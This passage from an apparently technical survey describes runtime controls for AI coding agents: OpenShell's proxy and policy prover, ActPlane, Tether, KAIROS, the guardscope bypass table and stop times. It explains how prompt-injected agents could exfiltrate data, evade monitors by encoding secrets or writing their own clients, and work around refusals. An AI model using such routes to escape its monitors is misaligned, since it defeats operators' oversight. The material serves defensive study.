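OpenShell also fixes part of the network setup at launch. It gives the sandbox its own network namespace and a proxy that handles all ordinary outgoing connections. Both stay in place for as long as the sandbox exists. A live update changes only what the proxy allows. If the developer deletes every network rule, the proxy blocks all connections.

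### When a file rule can't take effect

The `compatibility` setting has two values, which differ in how they handle problems at startup:

| Problem | `best_effort` (the default) | `hard_requirement` |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel doesn't support Landlock | Warns and starts without Landlock | Refuses to start |
| OpenShell can't open one listed path | Skips the path and applies the other rules | Refuses to start |
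| OpenShell can't open any listed path | Warns and starts without Landlock | Refuses to start |

Landlock's rules only grant access, so skipping one path leaves the agent with less access than the developer intended. A misspelt project directory would make the bug fix fail, but it wouldn't expose another file. The other two cases are dangerous because the agent runs with no Landlock limits on files, and the only sign is a warning in the log.

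NVIDIA calls the default suitable for most deployments. One reason is that a policy may list a directory that some images lack. OpenShell already checks that the standard paths it adds exist, so `hard_requirement` mainly catches mistakes in paths the developer wrote. As with Sandlock, refusing to start is safer for an agent that works without approval prompts. Even `hard_requirement` guarantees only the file rights that OpenShell requests, which in April 2026 were those in Landlock's second version. That version doesn't cover truncating files.

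### One request through the proxy

In step 23 the agent runs `uv` to download the missing test library. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* and the design document describe the checks:

1. `uv` opens a connection to the registry, and the connection goes to the proxy.
2. The proxy identifies the destination and the program that opened the connection. It passes both to a policy engine, which looks for a block that lists them together.
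3. The proxy recognises encrypted traffic from its first bytes and decrypts it. This works because the sandbox trusts a temporary certificate authority that OpenShell created.
4. The proxy reads the method and path of the web request and compares them with the rules for that destination. A rule that denies a request overrides any rule that allows it.
5. If the request passes, the proxy adds any credential it needs and forwards it to the registry. Otherwise the proxy refuses it and logs the reason.

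The policy for the bug fix would produce these results:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `uv` downloads a library from the registry | Allowed | Host, program and method all match |
| `curl` downloads the same library | Refused | The block doesn't list `curl` |
| `uv` uploads a package to the registry | Refused | `read-only` doesn't cover uploads |
| `git` pushes to `acme/shop` before the developer adds `push_fix` | Refused | No block lists GitHub |
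| `git` pushes to `acme/shop` afterwards | Allowed | Host, program, method and path all match |
| `git` pushes to `attacker/dump` afterwards | Refused | The path is different |

A rule that named only GitHub's address would have allowed the last request, so checking paths removes much of the unneeded access. Path checks wouldn't necessarily have stopped the attack on Claude Cowork, because these rules check a web request's method, path and query but not the access key it carries.

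Checking which program makes a request is less precise than it looks when that program can run arbitrary code. NVIDIA's example policy lets `/usr/bin/node` contact the npm package registry. Node runs any JavaScript file, so a prompt-injected agent could write its own script and run it with the same network access. An agent limited to GET requests can also leak part of a secret by putting it in the URL path, if an attacker can read the server's logs.

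### Credentials the agent never holds

The agent needs a GitHub token for the push, but OpenShell gives it a placeholder such as `openshell:resolve:env:GITHUB_TOKEN`. Git sends the placeholder in place of the token. Once the request has passed the network checks, the supervisor confirms that this credential may go to this destination, then replaces the placeholder with the real token.

As with Docker's credential proxy, a prompt-injected agent can leak only the placeholder, not the real token. The placeholder is useless elsewhere because only the supervisor can exchange it for the token.

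According to NVIDIA's documentation for the current 0.1.x releases of OpenShell, an operator can replace or revoke a credential during a run, but adding a new environment variable requires a new process. A program receives its environment variables at exec. They contain a placeholder instead of the token itself, and the placeholder stays the same, so the operator can change the token without restarting the agent.

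OpenShell can also replace placeholders inside the body of a request, but this is off by default. Turning it on could be risky with a service that publishes what it receives. If the developer enabled it for GitHub's API and let the agent create issues, a prompt-injected agent could put the placeholder in a public issue, and the proxy would insert the real token before GitHub published it.

### Changing the rules during the run

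To add the push rule, the developer adds the block to the policy file and submits it:

```shell
openshell policy set bugfix-agent --policy updated.yaml --wait
```

The gateway checks that the locked sections are unchanged, then stores the file as a new version. In the April design, the supervisor polls the gateway for a newer version every 10 seconds by default. The supervisor loads the whole policy into a new rule engine before replacing the old one, so the proxy never applies a partial update. With `--wait`, the command returns once the sandbox has loaded the policy or reported a failure.

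If the new policy contains an error, the supervisor keeps the old one. This is sensible when the developer is adding a permission, because a typo then doesn't interrupt the agent. But when the developer is revoking a permission, the failed update leaves the agent with access it should have lost. The same happens if the supervisor can't reach the gateway. A developer who is revoking access therefore needs to check that the new policy has loaded.

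Live rules reduce the unused permissions in the running example. Suppose the developer allows registry access just before step 6, withdraws it after step 23, and allows the push just before step 40. The agent then holds registry access for 18 steps and uses it in two, which leaves 16 unused right-steps instead of 77. Withdrawing access after the first download and restoring it before the second would bring the number to zero but would require two more policy changes.

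The developer doesn't know these step numbers in advance, but a refusal can show when the agent needs access. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes a feature that lets the agent respond to a refusal by proposing a narrow network rule, which the developer approves or rejects from outside the sandbox. The agent can wait for the answer and then retry in the same sandbox.

An attacker can exploit this too, because a prompt-injected agent can submit a request with a plausible explanation. The developer sees the proposed rule and may notice an unfamiliar host. But a developer who gets many proposals may start approving them without much attention, as Claude Code's users did.

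### How far a live change reaches

A new policy doesn't affect everything that is already in progress. NVIDIA's May 2026 documentation distinguishes several cases:

| Traffic when the new policy loads | What happens |
|---|---|
| A connection the agent has not yet opened | The proxy checks it against the new policy |
| An open connection carrying inspected web requests | The proxy closes it before forwarding another request, and the client usually reconnects under the new policy |
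| A raw stream that the proxy is already forwarding | It continues under the old decision |

The second row matters because programs often keep a connection open to save time. If the developer withdraws registry access after step 23, `uv` can't keep downloading through a connection it opened earlier.

Raw streams include non-web traffic and encrypted connections that the operator has told the proxy not to decrypt. They also include WebSockets, which keep a two-way channel open after an initial web request, and long responses that a server sends piece by piece. Suppose the developer had allowed the agent to connect to a server over an unusual database protocol, then found it copying customer records there. Removing the rule would block new connections, but the developer would have to delete the sandbox to stop the transfer already under way.

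During the 10-second wait, an agent with a 100-megabit-per-second connection can send about 125 megabytes. Live rules are therefore better for removing permissions the agent no longer needs than for interrupting an attack.

### The gateway and the supervisor

Anyone who can submit a policy to the gateway can loosen a sandbox's network rules. An administrator can also set one policy for all sandboxes, which overrides their individual policies and blocks changes to them. This can cut off a compromised service everywhere at once, but an attacker with the same access could open every sandbox to the internet.

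Access to the gateway therefore needs strong protection. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* reports that since version 0.1.6, released on 27 October 2026, operators have had to configure authentication before the gateway will start. An attacker who takes over the gateway still can't loosen a running agent's locked file rules, but could start a new sandbox with weaker ones.

The supervisor needs protection from the agent. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, from May 2026, describes it as running inside each sandbox, where it starts the agent as a restricted child process. An agent that broke out of those restrictions would have been close to the program that checks its requests and handles the real credentials. By October, NVIDIA described the supervisor as running "completely separate to the sandbox". This better fits Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof, though the separation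 still depends on the strength of the boundary between the supervisor and the sandbox.

### Proving that a policy stays under a ceiling

A person who reviews a proposed rule may miss how much it allows. For instance, the path `/**/git-receive-pack` looks like a rule about pushing code, but its two asterisks match every repository on GitHub.

The policy prover compares a proposed policy with a maximum policy, or ceiling, written by the organization. Let P(x) be true if the proposed policy allows request x, and M(x) be true if the ceiling allows it. The prover looks for a request that satisfies:

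P(x) ∧ ¬M(x)

The proposal stays within the ceiling if there is no request that the proposal would allow and the ceiling would forbid. Testing can't establish this, because there are far too many possible paths to try. A solver instead treats the patterns as logical formulas and checks all the matching requests together.

Suppose the company's ceiling allows Git pushes only to repositories under `/acme/`. For the rule with two asterisks, the prover could return a push to `/attacker/dump.git` as a counterexample. It would accept the narrower rule in `push_fix` if it can model every setting the rule uses. NVIDIA says human and AI reviewers can use this evidence to assess a proposed change.

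In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, Watson (2026) relates the method to earlier work at Amazon's cloud division on proving properties of access policies. The first version of OpenShell's prover, from March 2026, was narrower in scope. It used the solver Z3 to check whether data could leave a sandbox and whether an agent could write despite a policy meant to be read-only. One of the project's developers contributed the code in *feat(prover): add OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP)* (zredlined, 2026).

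A later OpenShell draft added the ceiling check and a "narrowness budget", which scores how much a proposal adds to the current policy. A rule for one exact address could fit a small budget, while a broad pattern would trigger a review, so developers could have fewer proposals to read. The draft wasn't ready to merge, and it didn't approve policies with features it didn't yet model, such as deny rules and limits on query parameters. The `push_fix` block has a query limit, so the draft would have sent it back for review even though the limit makes the rule stricter.

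In November, Raman announced in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (2026) that OpenShell is adopting Cedar, an open policy language that came from Amazon. One reason is that comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches a correct answer. Raman also hopes to add temporal policies, which depend on what happened earlier, such as a ban on sending data after reading a secret.

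These two aims may conflict. Amazon has a related language called Dogwood that supports rules about past actions. InfoQ (2026) reports that Cedar's formal analysis can't handle a set of policies that uses such rules, which is why Amazon made Dogwood a separate language. For some rules, an operator may therefore have to choose between taking earlier actions into account and being able to prove what the policy allows.

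### What the proof leaves to people

NVIDIA says the prover covers "modeled permissions" within boundaries that the operator defines. A proof shows that a policy allows nothing beyond those boundaries, so its usefulness depends on how well the operator sets them. If the company's security team wrote `/**` in a boundary where it meant `/acme/**`, the prover would correctly approve a policy that lets the agent push the source code to an attacker's repository.

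Whoever writes the ceiling also has to know what each permission makes possible, including any automated build that a push triggers. The prover can account for a credential's permissions if somebody has modelled them, but it can't analyze the code in the push.

Several sandboxes together can create a risk that none of them has alone. One agent might read private data and write to a shared folder, while another reads that folder and has internet access. The data could then get out through the second agent, even if each policy is within its ceiling. In April 2026, zredlined listed reasoning across sandboxes as future work in *feat(prover): OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP) roadmap*.

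The proof also covers only the written policy, not the programs that enforce it, so a bug in the proxy could let a forbidden request through despite the proof.

### Claims and outside assessments

The performance figures in NVIDIA's October announcement are mostly about its Vera processors. NVIDIA claims that Vera delivers up to twice the performance of conventional server processors on important agent tasks. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out NVIDIA hardware, found that sandboxes started more than three times as fast and agent loops ran 1.8 times as fast on Vera. These figures don't show how much delay OpenShell's proxy adds to a request or how many attacks its policies stop.

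NVIDIA says OpenShell enforces policy where it "cannot be influenced by model output". This is a reasonable description for a policy that is already loaded, because the proxy applies the same rules whatever the model writes. But the policy advisor lets the model propose new rules, and the wording of a proposal may influence the person or model that approves it.

Red Hat, an NVIDIA partner, claims that an injected instruction to read `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists a machine's user accounts, "hits a kernel-level wall". But according to NVIDIA's May documentation, OpenShell adds `/etc` to the readable paths by default, so the read would probably succeed. This does little harm, because the file in a sandbox seldom contains anything secret. But it shows that the protection comes from the paths in the policy, so an operator should read the defaults before relying on them.

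The French trade publication LeMagIT, a more independent source, welcomed the use of familiar components in *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026), but judged that the cost and management effort currently look considerable. The policy for the running example shows some of that effort. To allow one push, the developer had to know which two requests Git makes, which helper program sends them and which paths they use. Another tool would need its own rule, and an update to Git could move the helper program and break the existing rule.

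## Checks made while the agent runs, and which actions they reach

OpenShell's proxy checks network requests, but an agent can delete a folder or start a background program without sending any. Other live checks run closer to the model or the hardware. Where a check runs determines which actions it can stop and how much information is available to it about them.

### Four places for a check

A gateway sits between the harness and its tool servers. When the agent calls a tool over the network, the gateway receives the full request, including the tool's name and arguments, and can refuse it before the server acts. The open-source agentgateway and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit work this way.

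A check inside the harness runs just before the harness carries out a call. It covers shell commands and local tools as well as remote tools, and it can use the session's history. Claude Code's permission prompts and auto mode are checks of this kind.

A kernel hook runs when a process starts a program, opens a file or makes a connection. On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel and attach them to such events. The administrator can replace these programs at any time, unlike a process's Landlock rules.

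Suppose the agent in the running example has three ways to push its fix in step 40. Each check then has different information to work with:

| How the agent pushes | Gateway | Check in the harness | Kernel hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a GitHub tool server | Repository and branch | Tool name and arguments | A network connection |
| Runs `git push` in the shell | Nothing | The command | `git` starting and connecting |
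| Runs `release.sh`, a script that contains `git push` | Nothing | The script's name | `git` starting and connecting |

A harness check could open the script and read it, but a script can also assemble its commands while it runs.

An attacker who takes over the host can switch off kernel hooks. NVIDIA Sentry runs on a separate processor, BlueField-4, which handles a machine's networking and storage. NVIDIA describes it as a trusted domain isolated from the host system, so an attacker on the host shouldn't be able to disable the monitoring. This makes Sentry's position the strongest of the four on Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof. According to NVIDIA, Sentry checks for suspicious behaviour and departures from policy, and can quarantine an agent. The company's product page gives no detection rate. A monitor outside the host also relies on indirect signs of what an agent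 is doing, so it probably provides less information about the purpose of an action than a check in the harness.

### Kernel rules that depend on earlier events

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy system built on eBPF hooks. The team first studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for coding agents, and found 1,361 statements that required, forbade or set conditions on an action. About 16% of the statements depended on several events in order, such as "run tests before committing", and 81% of the projects had at least one such statement. Only 26.4% of the statements that an operating system could check named the exact commands and files involved. Writing rules for the rest requires knowledge of the project or the current task.

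In ActPlane's language, a rule for the running example could look like this:

```
source AGENT = exec "coding-agent"
rule tests-before-push:
  kill exec "git" "push"
  if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "**/*.py"
  because "Run the tests before pushing."
```

The rule allows the push only if the tests have passed since the last change to the source code. Otherwise ActPlane kills the `git` process and gives the agent the explanation in the last line. A rule can also `block` an action before it happens, or `notify` the agent without stopping anything.

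ActPlane lets agents write such rules, since an agent has usually read the project. The operator loads safety rules before the agent starts. The agent can add to them later but can't weaken them. A hijacked agent could leave out its own rules, so only the operator's rules protect against an attacker.

Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules on 190 coding sessions generated by a language model. For each rule, two sessions complied and three broke it: one through an ordinary tool call, one through a script, and one through an innocent-looking file. ActPlane, which checks actions in the kernel, detected 77.2% of the violations. Three checks on tool calls detected 34–40%, and almost never dealt successfully with the innocent-looking files. ActPlane also wrongly interfered in 18 of the 76 compliant sessions, 17 times because a rule was too broad, so writing good rules remains difficult even when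 the check is in the kernel.

When ActPlane gave a reason, the agent complied after 97.7% of detected violations. A version that returned only a refusal, as Landlock does, detected about as many violations, but the agent complied after only 31.4% of them. A language model judged these outcomes, and people who reviewed a sample agreed with it. Agents tend to look for another route after an unexplained error, so a clear refusal may also reduce the overeager behaviour in Anthropic's log.

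ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% with 32 rules, and a build of the Linux kernel by up to 8.4% with 100 rules. An agent can evade its rules about commands fairly easily, for example by writing its own Git client instead of running `git`. The hooks would still register that client's file writes and connections, but ActPlane doesn't inspect file contents.

### No sending after reading a secret

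Schneider's monitor for this policy stores one bit, so once the agent reads a secret, the monitor blocks all sending for the rest of the run. ActPlane keeps more state by labelling each process that reads the secret. The label spreads to that process's children, to files that any labelled process writes, and to other processes that read those files. A rule can then block connections from labelled processes only.

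In the running example, the test program receives the label when it reads the database password in step 12. The package installer in step 23 is a different process, so it can still reach the registry unless it has also received the label. But the agent reads the test results, and if the label passes to the harness with them, every later command inherits it. Steps 23 and 40 then fail, as they would under Schneider's monitor.

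*Tether* presents a system that keeps similar records and comes with proofs about its policy. It stores a label for each file, σ(f), and one for everything the agent has read so far, T. In a simple case the labels are Public and Sensitive. Let x ⊔ y be the stricter of two labels. The records change as follows:

- When the agent reads file f, T becomes T ⊔ σ(f).
- When the agent writes text of its own to f, σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T.
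- When a command copies f to g without displaying it, σ(g) becomes σ(f), or the label of g's folder if that is stricter.

Tether allows an upload of f only if T ⊔ σ(f) is Public. In the paper's example, an agent may send status reports to GitHub but must not send `servers.csv`, a company's inventory:

| Command | T afterwards | Label of `report.txt` afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | Public | Public | Allowed |
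| Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Public | Sensitive | Allowed |
| Upload `report.txt` again | Public | Sensitive | Refused |
| Upload `status.txt`, an unrelated file | Public | Sensitive | Allowed |

The first and third commands are identical, so a fixed rule can't allow one and refuse the other. Copying the inventory through several temporary files wouldn't help the agent, because the label moves with each copy. The last upload succeeds because the agent never displayed the inventory, so T stayed Public.

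To find out what a command does, Tether runs it on a disposable layer over the file system, records its system calls and holds its network requests in a proxy. It translates the record into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows everything, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

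System calls don't show how a program uses the data it reads, so Tether treats a script that reads one file and then writes another as having copied the first into the second. In step 12 of the running example, the test program reads the password and prints its results to the agent. Tether would treat the password as something the agent has read and make T Sensitive, so it would refuse the download in step 23 unless the operator had approved the registry as a destination for sensitive data. That approval would also let the agent send the password to the registry. Labels on individual files are therefore most useful when the agent doesn't need any output from the program that handles the secret.

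### What Tether's proofs and tests cover

Tether's policy uses Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The policy for the experiments has 24 rules, and the paper proves seven guarantees about it for runs of any length. Two of these are that data labelled Secret never enters the agent's context and that it never leaves the local network.

Unlike Cedar's automatic analysis, Tether can handle rules about past actions, because it doesn't depend on a procedure that always finds the answer. Someone has to write each proof, in this case with a language model's help, and Lean then checks it.

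The proofs start from the actions Tether infers, so they don't cover mistakes in the inference. The researchers tested for such mistakes with randomly generated file operations and with an agent instructed to evade the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed the gaps it found.

They also replayed recorded sessions from two benchmarks of system administration and software engineering. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in scope and interrupted 74 of 1,590 honest sessions, or 4.7%. Claude Code's auto mode, running Claude Sonnet 5, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the honest sessions. It missed attacks inside scripts whose behaviour wasn't visible from the command line. Most of Tether's false alarms came from unrequested edits to protected files, such as a package installation changing the list of user accounts.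 Another 17 came from broad searches that happened to open a secret file.

The perfect score covers only "in scope" sessions, meaning those in which every command ran in the foreground and had effects Tether could model. The paper estimates that judging 28.2% of sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other requires understanding content, for example to spot malicious code in a file the agent may edit. No monitor of this type can decide those cases. Tether can also refuse all background processes and database connections, but then the tests in the running example couldn't use their database.

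The policy probably also fit the benchmarks well because the researchers had refined it on benchmark sessions. A new project might produce more false alarms at first. The prototype is slow because it records system calls with `strace`, a debugging tool. So far, it decrypts web traffic only for simulated services.

### Delaying a decision with KAIROS

Tether decides on each command before its effects become permanent, but the evidence needed to judge a command sometimes appears only later. For example, a setup guide might tell an agent to install a Git hook that runs at every commit. An attacker could use such a hook to steal a key, but many projects have harmless hooks, so refusing them all would break ordinary work.

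Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, treat the agent's actions as transactions, much as a database can hold a group of changes and then keep or cancel them together. KAIROS runs the agent in a microVM and checks file changes and network requests at its boundary. A tool call and a script look the same there, so the agent can't avoid the check by changing tools. For each action, KAIROS goes through these steps:

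1. If the operator's policy forbids the action, KAIROS refuses it.
2. KAIROS checks whether the values that direct the action, such as a web address or a recipient, come from a source the operator trusts. It also checks whether the destination may receive the data.
3. If both answers are yes, KAIROS releases the action.
4. Otherwise it defers the action, and a second language model or a person decides later.

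In the example with the hook, KAIROS defers the write to a temporary layer, and the agent carries on as if the file existed. When the agent makes a commit, the hook tries to send out a private key, and the policy blocks the request. That attempt is evidence of what the hook does, so the second model discards the file before it reaches the developer's real project.

KAIROS can delay a file change or a request that alters something on a server, and gives the agent a placeholder reply in the meantime. It can't delay the library download in step 23, because the agent needs the library to continue, so the second model has to decide at once. When KAIROS cancels an action later, it can't erase the agent's memory of it, so it tells the agent that the action never took effect.

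The researchers tested KAIROS on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, as the agent:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL, which fixes its plan before reading outside data | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |

A version of KAIROS that refused every uncertain action stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7% of the ordinary tasks. The policy therefore provides most of the security, and the delayed decisions let the agent finish its work. The policy released 83% of actions in ordinary runs without using the second model.

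KAIROS did less well in two other tests. When an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds to get past the defence, 8.8% succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of open-ended tasks, down from the 55.5% reported without a defence, partly because later steps depended on actions that KAIROS was holding.

The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so none of these attacks ran against the actual microVM boundary. Hempel and colleagues instead used an adapter that turned each simulated call into an event for KAIROS and supplied tool names and arguments, which can't be observed at the boundary. They measured the boundary's delay separately, at about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per web request. No experiment has yet shown how well the policy works with only the information available at the boundary.

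KAIROS identifies trusted and sensitive values by matching text, so an agent can evade it by encoding a secret before sending it. The researchers exclude deliberate disguises from their claims. KAIROS also allows all traffic to the model's provider, because the agent can't run without it. The attack on Claude Cowork used that route to upload files to an attacker's Anthropic account, so KAIROS as described would probably allow it.

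### Fifteen ways for an agent to act

Each of these systems protects only against actions that reach its checks. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, November 2026) examines which actions those are, listing 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect and eight deployment designs. One design has no controls, three use a gateway, three put the check in the harness (one of these also has a gateway), and one works in the kernel.

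An action is "checked" if it passes a point where the control makes a decision. It is "prevented" if something outside the policy blocks it, such as a firewall that refuses all direct connections. An action that is neither checked nor prevented is "bypassed". "Depends" means the outcome varies with how the operator connects the parts. The researchers derived the results in the table from the designs. The three harness designs share a column because their results are identical.

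| How the action takes effect | Gateway | Gateway and firewall | Gateway for all tool servers, and firewall | Harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool changes only the harness's memory | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| The harness process uses a file or socket directly | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| The harness starts a shell or other program | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
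| A program connects directly to the network | Bypassed | Prevented | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
| A program uses a local service, which may pass the request on | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| The harness calls a tool server over the web | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| The harness calls a local tool server through pipes | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
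| The harness calls a local tool server through a socket | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| One tool calls another tool server | Depends | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| The agent gives work to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| The agent submits a job to a scheduler or system service | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends |
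| A program keeps running after its tool call has ended | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| The harness acts on the model's text without a tool call | Bypassed | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| The harness sends a tool server a request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| A tool server sends a request back to the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |

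In theory, a simple gateway always checks one path, the harness designs check five and the kernel checks 13. Five paths bypass every design except the kernel's: direct use of files and sockets, local services, scheduled jobs, programs left running and requests from tool servers. Adding a gateway to a harness check gives the operator more information about some calls but doesn't cover any of these five paths.

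The entry for direct file use is debatable. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as examples, but a harness can check a call to these tools before any file is touched. Gemini CLI's file tool made such a check when it refused to write outside the project folder. The entry is more convincing for harness code that opens files without going through the harness's permission system.

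### What happened in the measured runs

Toyoda and colleagues then built all eight designs and ran the same 15 actions on each. A script supplied the actions, so no language model took part. Before each run, they tried an action that the policy had to refuse, and went ahead only if the control blocked and logged it. During the run, Tracee, a separate eBPF sensor, recorded what reached the kernel. The researchers compared its record with the control's own log so that they credited a product only with checks it had made.

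Of the 15 actions, the harness designs checked only the seven that were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, used the network directly or accessed credentials, and all of them took effect without any check.

ActPlane, which the researchers used for the kernel design, checked seven actions. It allowed six and denied one, an attempt to start a program, which it killed. Eight other actions bypassed it. Seven were tool calls, and the eighth was a message sent over UDP, a known gap in its network hooks. The table of derived results lists tool calls as checked in the kernel, but the kernel can check a call only if there is a hook on the channel it uses, and ActPlane's hooks didn't cover the channels these calls used.

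Running ActPlane alongside a harness check would therefore have covered 14 of the 15 actions. The firewall in two of the gateway designs blocked both direct network actions, so adding it would also have stopped the UDP message. This suggests that operators gain more from combining checks at different positions than from adding another check at the same one. Most of the products the researchers classified are gateways or harness checks, and ActPlane was the only kernel-level control they could find to test.

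The 15 actions came from only four of the 15 paths: direct operations by the harness, direct network connections, tool calls over the web, and tool calls through pipes. The results for the other 11 paths, including every "depends", come from reasoning about the designs. The researchers compiled the list of paths in discussions with two AI models, so it may be incomplete.

The kernel result also depends heavily on one product and one machine. ActPlane failed to load on two of the three kernel versions the researchers tried. On the third, it ran in a mode that Zheng and colleagues say can kill a process after a forbidden operation but can't prevent the operation.

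An action counts as "checked" even if the control made the wrong decision about it. A gateway that approves every request would get full marks for the tool calls that pass through it. Toyoda and colleagues measured coverage and left attacks on the policies themselves for later work.

### Coverage against context

Most actions can be monitored from the kernel, but little information about their purpose is available there. When the agent pushes in step 40, a kernel hook can record that `git` connected to a certain address and which program started it, but not the tool name, the session or what the developer asked for. The hook also records events from unrelated programs, which an operator has to separate from the agent's.

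If the agent uses a GitHub tool server instead of the shell, a gateway receives the repository, the branch and the text of the change. A rule can compare these with the task, for example by allowing changes to only one repository. The gateway has no information about a push from the shell. A harness check can use the session's history and the shell command, but it can't observe what happens after the command starts.

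Tether and ActPlane record which data has reached which file or process, to recover some of the missing context. This works for rules about where data goes, but not for judging the code in the push.

### How quickly a control stops the agent

A check that blocks an action beforehand has nothing left to stop. Other controls respond after an agent has broken a rule, and companies have published very different response times for them. The figures start and end at different events, so they aren't directly comparable:

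| Control | Time | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActPlane | 176 microseconds (median) | Launch of a forbidden program | ActPlane reports the violation |
| NVIDIA Sentry | "Milliseconds" | Detection of a threat | Quarantine of the agent |
| OpenAI's Control Room | Up to 35 seconds | A stop order | The job gets no more model output |

Pogorelec (2026), in *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*, reports NVIDIA's claim that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its software boundary. NVIDIA's page refers to threats that Sentry has already detected, so the figure seems to exclude the time needed to detect one. An agent that uploads files to a permitted address never crosses the boundary, so Sentry might take much longer to notice it or miss it. Pogorelec also reports that ServiceNow, a business software company,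 can use the same architecture to revoke an agent's access within seconds.

OpenAI's figure applies to a whole research operation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) presents monitoring as one layer of protection alongside sandboxes and safeguards that block actions. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that can halt jobs that train models, test them or process data. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitor sends Control Room the job's identifier, and the software that runs the model refuses the job's next request for output. The delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is working to shorten, comes from a cache of earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers.

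The 35 seconds start only after a person or a monitor triggers the stop. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. An uncertain alert could therefore take 30 minutes and 35 seconds to halt a job, although monitors can pause a job automatically when the risk appears high.

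Stopping the model's output also doesn't necessarily stop the agent's programs. A large upload that has already started doesn't need the model, so it can continue until something closes the connection or shuts down the sandbox. Quarantine at the network card could end the upload if Sentry flags it as a violation.

At 100 megabits per second, an agent can send about 440 megabytes in 35 seconds. In 5 milliseconds it can send about 60 kilobytes, and a private key is usually smaller than 4 kilobytes. A faster response limits how much of a large database an attacker can copy, but the production key is safe only if a control blocks the read or holds the request before any data leaves.

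## Zero-trust identity for agents

The service that receives an agent's request can also refuse it. When the agent in the running example pushes its fix in step 40, the push reaches GitHub whether it came from a tool server, from `git` or from a script containing the command. GitHub can decide whether to accept the push based on who is calling, but only if the agent has its own identity, and often it doesn't. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly share their own passwords and keys with agents. The service then can't distinguish the agent from its user, and neither can anyone who reads the logs later.

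### Zero trust

Companies traditionally guarded the edge of their networks and let programs inside reach most internal services with little further checking. An agent that runs in the company's cluster is already inside, so an attacker who hijacks it gains that access. Under zero trust, a service authenticates and authorizes every caller, wherever on the network the call comes from. NIST set out the design in 2020 in Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*.

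The design separates access decisions from their enforcement. Tetrate, a networking software company, summarises the parts NIST describes. A policy enforcement point sits in the path of each request, much like OpenShell's proxy, and gets its decisions from a policy decision point. Inside the decision point, a policy engine decides whether to grant access, and a policy administrator has the enforcement point open or close the connection.

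NIST's draft guide *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) lists evidence the engine can use: the requester's identity and role, the health and credentials of the device, the sensitivity of the resource, the user's location, and whether the user is behaving as usual. If the request meets the policy, a secure session opens, and the assessment continues throughout the session.

Some of this evidence works better for people than for agents. A coding agent's behaviour changes with every bug it works on, so unusual behaviour is probably a weak warning sign. That makes it more important to know which agent is calling and what it is allowed to do.

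### How a program gets an identity

A program usually needs one secret to obtain another, and somebody has to store the first one safely. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for giving programs identities without long-lived secrets such as passwords. SPIRE, an implementation of SPIFFE, identifies a program from facts its machine can report about it.

An operator starts by registering the program, which SPIFFE calls a workload. According to SecureW2's *Workload Identity*, the entry contains a name for the workload, some facts it has to match, and a parent, which determines the node that may obtain this identity. For the coding agent in the example, the operator could run:

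```shell
spire-server entry create \
  -spiffeID spiffe://acme.example/agent/bugfix \
  -parentID spiffe://acme.example/node/sandbox-7 \
  -selector k8s:ns:coding-agents \
  -selector k8s:container-name:coder
```

The last two lines require the workload to run in a particular area of the cluster and in a container called `coder`. SPIRE then issues the identity in these steps:

1. A helper program on the node proves to the central SPIRE server which machine it is running on. This is node attestation. The evidence can come from the cloud provider, a security chip or a Kubernetes token. The server gives the helper a certificate of its own.
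2. The helper requests certificates for the workloads registered to its node and stores them until the workloads ask for them.
3. The coding agent's container connects to a local socket and asks for its identity, without presenting a password. The helper asks the node's operating system and Kubernetes which process is calling, and compares the answer with the registered facts. This is workload attestation.
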